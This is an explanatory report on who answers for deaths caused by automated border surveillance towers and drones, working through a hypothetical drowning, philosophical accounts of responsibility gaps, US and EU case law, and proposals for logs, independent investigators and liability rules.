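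The study would be slow because deaths are rare. Suppose one person dies near each site every four years, and researchers compare 200 sites that receive towers with 200 that wait. If towers reduce deaths by a fifth, the researchers would need six to seven years of records before installation and the same after to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. They could learn faster by also counting rescues, emergency calls and people who reach hospital with heatstroke, if agents recorded what first led them to each person. They would also need to track where volunteers search for bodies, since more searching near towers would find more bodies there.

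CBP plans to fit older towers with new software, which would allow researchers to study the effect of automation separately from the effect of the towers themselves. These towers have stood for years, so people who wanted to avoid them have had time to find other routes. If agents reach more people alive near upgraded towers than near similar towers still waiting for the upgrade, the software is probably the reason. If they do not, the people dying near those towers needed something other than better detection.

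## Who answers for harm?

A man's family will find it harder to know whom to blame if a drone frightens him into a river than if an officer pushes him in. Those who might be responsible for the drone's actions include a supervisor who was watching other screens, an official who chose the patrol area and a company hundreds of miles away.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine that learns causes harm, it can be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have some control over it and can roughly predict what it will do. When software keeps learning in use, its behaviour comes partly from data its maker never saw, and its operator cannot inspect what it has learned.

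Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning in 2007 to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. The commander who sent it could not predict or control which target it chose. Punishing the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it.

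Critics reply that designers, commanders and buyers remain responsible, because people can answer for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. A man who lets a vicious dog loose beside a school cannot know which child it will bite, but he is still to blame. Sparrow's defenders can say that this makes a commander reckless rather than guilty of the crime, so part of the blame still falls on no one. This gap matters less for border policing than for war crimes, because most deaths involving robots at borders would probably come from carelessness.

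### The person nearest the machine

A person can also get too much of the blame. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone, from causal responsibility, that person's influence on what happens. A border agent who must supervise nine drones has a large duty to oversee each one but may have very little influence on what it does.

When an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but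 Elish objects that public accounts dwelt on those mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped the pilots' work and skills.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the machine must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand what it can do and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

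Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine or approve its actions. A fully autonomous drone that drops life jackets could meet both. Even with an agent approving every flight, a drone could fail both if it does not respond to dangers on the ground and nobody has told the agent how it behaves.

### A man in the river

Shishkov, Hristozov and colleagues (2017), in *Drones in land border missions*, asked who would be responsible if a border drone caused an accident. The possibilities they listed were the hardware or software developers, the managers of the ground station, the lawmakers, and whoever decided to use drones in that situation.

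At 11 p.m., a man is walking beside a river swollen by two days of rain. A tower labels him as a person, and a drone takes off because the supervisor has not cancelled the flight. Trees hide him, so the drone's program brings it down to ten metres and switches on its searchlight. He backs away, and the drone follows. Ninety seconds later he falls down the bank and drowns.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
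|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, seven people in ten backed away from a low drone | Supplying the drone with its no-fly zone around water switched on |
| Contractor that installed it | The no-fly zone was off, and the map showed a river | Switching the zone on |
| Agency | Another man had fallen from this bank in March, and one supervisor covered nine drones | The patrol area, the staffing and the written rules |
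| Supervisor | The alert said "person"; her screen did not show the river; three other drones were flying | Recalling the drone within ninety seconds |
| Field agent | From a truck twenty minutes away, he heard on the radio that the man was near the bank | Asking the supervisor to recall the drone |

Douer and Meyer describe a measure of responsibility for cases in which several people contribute to an outcome:

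responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed for a person's choice to have made the difference. The developer, the contractor, the agency and the supervisor could each have prevented the death without anyone else acting differently, so N is 0 and each scores 1. The field agent's request would have worked only if the supervisor had been free to answer the radio, so the field agent's N is 1 and his score is a half.

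The scores add up to 4.5, so blaming the supervisor does not reduce anyone else's share. But the measure leaves out what people knew and how long they had. The supervisor had ninety seconds and incomplete information. The agency is most to blame because it had months, knew about the earlier fall and could change almost everything. The developer comes next if it withheld its test results, and the contractor's share depends on whether it asked the agency about the no-fly zone.

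An agency would find it hard to claim it didn't know about staffing problems if auditors had already warned it, as GAO warned CBP about its monitoring posts on the northern border.

The drone fails the tracking condition because it responded to the instruction to keep the man in view, but not to the river or his fear. Whether it also fails the tracing condition is less certain. The developer knew that people back away from a low drone, and the agency knew that the riverbank was dangerous, but if nobody knew both, nobody understood what the drone was likely to do there. The agency could prevent this by requiring a named official to read the test results and the map before approving each patrol area.

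How much the supervisor answers for depends on the stage of human control. Under direct control, she would have brought the drone down to ten metres herself and watched the man step back, and she would bear much more of the blame. If the launch had needed her approval, she would answer for sending the drone, but she would answer for its low approach only if someone had told her about that behaviour. In the case as described, she only failed to stop the flight while three others also needed her attention. Her name also appears beside the flight in the records, which puts her in the moral crumple zone.

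If the system were fully autonomous, investigators would have no supervisor to blame and would have to look at the officials who wrote the launch conditions. A supervisor with little real control can therefore make it harder to hold those officials responsible, even though she sometimes prevents a death.

Matthias's responsibility gap would appear if the drone had learned, after months in service, that flying lower kept people in view for longer. Nobody would have chosen that behaviour or known about it, but whoever let the software change without retesting it can answer for that decision. If the agency had retested it carefully and still missed the problem, the death would be more like one caused by a hidden flaw in a bridge. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the family would still need compensation.

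### Suing over a death at the US border

A law from 1871 lets people sue state and local police for violating the Constitution, but no equivalent law covers federal officers. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents who had entered his home without a warrant and used excessive force. The Court extended the ruling twice, most recently in 1980, and has refused to extend it since.

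*Hernandez v. Mesa* (2020) arose after a Border Patrol agent on US soil shot across the border and killed Sergio Adrián Hernández Güereca, a 15-year-old Mexican (Constitutional Law Reporter, *SCOTUS Sides With Patrol Agent in Cross-Border Shooting Case*, 2020). The Supreme Court ruled five to four that his parents could not sue the agent for damages, citing foreign relations and national security. The US government had declined to prosecute the agent, and Mexico had failed to get him extradited. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that for injuries like this "it is *Bivens* or nothing" (Howe, *Justices block cross-border shooting lawsuit*, 2020).

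*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) went further, because the injured man was an American on his own land. Robert Boule, who ran an inn beside the Canadian border, said that Border Patrol agent Erik Egbert shoved him against a vehicle and threw him to the ground after he asked Egbert to leave. The Court barred the suit. According to a summary by the National Association for Public Defense, the majority said that a court was plainly not competent to authorise damages against Border Patrol agents generally.

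Sotomayor (2022), in *Egbert v. Boule*, objected that the case had little to do with national security, since the foreign guest Egbert wanted to question had already cleared customs at an airport. She also noted that CBP's own investigation had found misconduct serious enough to justify removing Egbert. Earlier rulings she discussed bar *Bivens* suits against federal agencies and companies working for them. The family of the man in the river therefore could not use *Bivens* against the supervisor, the agency or the contractor. The Court may soon narrow the remedy again. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that the Court will hear the case of a federal prisoner who says he was denied treatment for a broken tailbone.

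Even without this barrier, the family might have no constitutional claim. The man never submitted to the drone and it never touched him, so under *Hodari D.* it did not seize him. In *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), a police car chasing a motorcycle killed a passenger who had fallen off. The Supreme Court held that the officer had not violated the Constitution, because he had not intended any harm unrelated to making an arrest. A drone supervisor would have the same defence.

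The family's better option is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. But the government is immune when employees exercise discretion, even if they abuse it, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* explains. The family would argue that the supervisor should have recalled the drone, and the government would reply that how to patrol a river at night is a policy decision.

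Courts do not apply this exception when an employee breaks a specific, mandatory rule. A ban on low flights within a hundred metres of water would therefore strengthen the family's case far more than an instruction to "use good judgement near hazards". This gives agencies a reason to keep their safety rules vague.

The Act also excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, so it could matter which side of the boundary in the Rio Grande the man drowned on. Outsiders can't easily tell how often people file such claims. CBP declined to tell the Washington Post how many it had received the previous year, according to the Post's story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

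The family could also sue the developer under state law for selling a dangerous product. The developer would have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the developer disclosed the dangers it knew about. It would lose this defence if it hid its test results. Courts disagree about how far the defence applies outside the military. In November 2026, Constitutional Law Reporter noted that the Supreme Court had limited a related argument, that federal law blocks state-law claims against military contractors.

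### Two families of rulings in Europe

To win compensation from Frontex, a claimant must show unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them. *Frontex before the EU Courts* (Kunst, 2026) analyses two judgments of 18 December 2025 that make this easier.

Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, said that he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 to ask for asylum. He said police took his group's phones and forced the group back out to sea, while a Frontex surveillance plane flew over several times. The EU's General Court dismissed his claim for damages because he could not prove conclusively that he had been there. The higher court reversed that decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025). It held that a victim needs only prima facie evidence, which is an account detailed, specific and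 consistent enough to call for an investigation. The General Court must then obtain the relevant records from Frontex.

This ruling matters especially for drones, because the agency holds the video and the person below usually has no evidence. Commentators differ on how far the ruling goes. Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the burden of proof as shifting to Frontex. Kunst reads it more cautiously, arguing that the Court did not reverse the burden, but that judges must treat a fact as proved if nobody rebuts the prima facie evidence for it.

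The other case, *WS*, concerned a Syrian family of six whom Greece and Frontex flew to Türkiye in 2016, days after the family said they wanted asylum. The General Court had found no causal link between Frontex's conduct and the family's harm, because Frontex does not decide asylum claims. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025) explains that the higher court disagreed because Frontex had to check that a written return decision existed for each passenger, and that it can be liable alongside Greece for violations during the flight. If the law gave the contractor in the river case a duty to check the no-fly zone, similar reasoning would prevent it from arguing that it only supplied equipment.

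Both cases went back to the General Court, which had apparently not ruled again by early December 2026. Kunst thinks the family has relatively good prospects but that Hamoudi may struggle to prove causation. She also says that Frontex's era of escaping accountability is over, which seems premature while neither case has produced compensation.

A third case, *FM v Frontex*, deals directly with aerial surveillance. A Sudanese asylum seeker in Libya wants Frontex to stop giving Libyan authorities the positions of migrants' boats. In April 2025 the General Court declined to dismiss the case at the outset, and it was still pending in February 2026. A post on Verfassungsblog argues that a causal link between Frontex's sharing of positions and the abuse is plausible, since Frontex can foresee what will happen to passengers whom Libyan forces catch. The obstacle to establishing that link is that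 Libyan officers intercept the boats and guards ashore commit the abuse.

Suing a European state over events off Libya may be even harder. The European Court of Human Rights refused to consider *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, a complaint about a Libyan interception in 2017, because Italy did not control the area or the Libyan crew. EU Law Analysis (2026) contrasts that decision with the stricter approach to Frontex in the EU's own courts.

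The European Court of Human Rights has required authorities at a land border to make at least a brief check before removing people. Its judgments of 24 November 2026 concerned people whom Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had sent back to Belarus, which had pushed migrants across the border to destabilise its neighbours. According to the court's *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), authorities in that situation must first detect people who are evidently vulnerable, such as children or the sick, or who have a specific basis for claiming an evident and immediate risk. Nobody could make that check if a drone chased a group back into Belarus with no officer watching or listening.

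### Nobody's job to ask

Courts hear only the cases that someone brings, and the families of many people who die at borders never learn how it happened. Official reviews could fill this gap, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that CBP has no requirement or process for investigating a death near a tower as a possible surveillance failure. Sources told MIT Technology Review that the agency had never audited these deaths, though it had been able to since at least 2015.

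CBP deletes tower video after the usual 30 days unless an internal review stops it. There is no process for starting a review, so video of a death will often be gone before anyone finds the body. GAO also found that CBP had left many deaths out of its tracking system.

In October 2025, DHS closed an office that oversaw its spending. Reviewing budgets is very different from investigating a drowning, but it lets someone outside a programme ask whether the equipment works before the department buys more.

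DHS also reduces scrutiny of detection towers by not classing them as AI that affects people's rights. The 2024 federal rules required agencies using AI in that category to assess its effects in advance, monitor it in use and, where practicable, give people it harmed a way to seek human review. DHS argues that the towers only detect, but EFF replies that they can take high-resolution images for the government to analyse later, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border*. DHS's reasoning would be weaker still for a tower that could launch a drone. Assessing the tower and the drone separately could leave nobody responsible for checking what they do together.

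Secrecy around EU border research can hide who was supposed to control what. *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024) describes more than a year of requests for documents about this research, including the ROBORDER patrol robots. The EU's research agency at first refused to disclose how the project had evaluated its system, citing public security and commercial interests. It later released information on the method, but not the draft concept of operations, even in redacted form. That document set out how the robots were meant to work and the legal and ethical requirements for them, so it would have helped outsiders apply the tracing condition.

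Frontex similarly refused to give Sea-Watch, a German rescue group, photographs and videos of its air operation on 30 July 2021, Eunews (2024) reported. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics had to reconstruct that day from flight paths. The EU General Court partly annulled the refusal in April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex*.

Frontex's director can suspend or end an operation over serious rights violations but did not use this power in 2025, according to World Border Security Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*. That could mean no operation deserved suspension, or that the director is a poor judge of the agency's own work.

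### Records that outlast the body

A useful event log for the river case would record the supervisor's name, the launch time, the label on her screen, the drone's height, the number of other flights she was supervising, and who had left the no-fly zone off. If it recorded only her failure to cancel, it would be easier to blame her alone.

Keeping such records need not be expensive. If a tower tracked ten objects at a time and saved 100 bytes on each every second, it would produce 86 megabytes a day. All 803 existing towers would produce about 25 terabytes a year, which would fit on a couple of large hard drives. Video takes far more space, but an agency could save short clips from each alert and drone flight. The EU's AI Act will require authorities that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may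 be too short when someone's remains lie in the desert for a year before they are found.

Longer storage also worsens the privacy problem for people who live near the towers. One compromise would be to lock older records and let only an independent investigator open them after a death or serious injury.

That investigator should not work for the border agency. American air accident investigators offer a model. Their job is to find causes and recommend changes, and the law keeps their reports out of damages trials so that people can speak more freely. MIT Technology Review counted about 1,050 deaths within range of towers over roughly eleven years, or about two a week. A modest team could handle that number, though many cases would end without an answer. Within days of a drowning like the one above, the team could recommend switching on the no-fly zone everywhere, long before a court decided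 who was at fault.

Strict liability would make the agency pay for harm its robots cause, whether or not anyone was careless. The family would no longer have to prove whose mistake it was, but they would still have to show that the drone caused the fall. This closes the responsibility gap for compensation but not for blame. Paying from public funds may not change an agency's behaviour unless the money comes out of the drone programme's own budget. A badly drafted rule could discourage rescue flights, so lawmakers should exempt drones that are only looking for people in distress.

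In the United States, only Congress could introduce this rule, because the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow strict liability. A 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *ICE and CBP Constitutional Accountability Act*, would instead let people sue when an agent violates their rights. Under the House version, the government would be liable even if the agent had followed official policy, according to Congress Docket. The bill would help someone like Boule, but it might not help the man in the river, because the drone may not have violated his rights.

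The EU has moved closer to strict liability for manufacturers. Its new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. A drone sold with its no-fly zones switched off might count as defective. The rules do not make a border agency liable for choosing a dangerous patrol area.

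A public register could list each type of border robot, the actions it takes without human approval, its tested error rates and any deaths linked to it. It would not need to reveal the robots' exact locations, which smugglers could use. The AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but puts those used for policing and migration in a section the public cannot see.

Publishing information will not be enough if nobody has to act on it. As EFF points out, official reports on failing border cameras have been public since at least the mid-2000s, but politicians kept funding the towers. Congress could make a register more effective by withholding money for new machines until the agency publishes test results and death reviews for those already in use.
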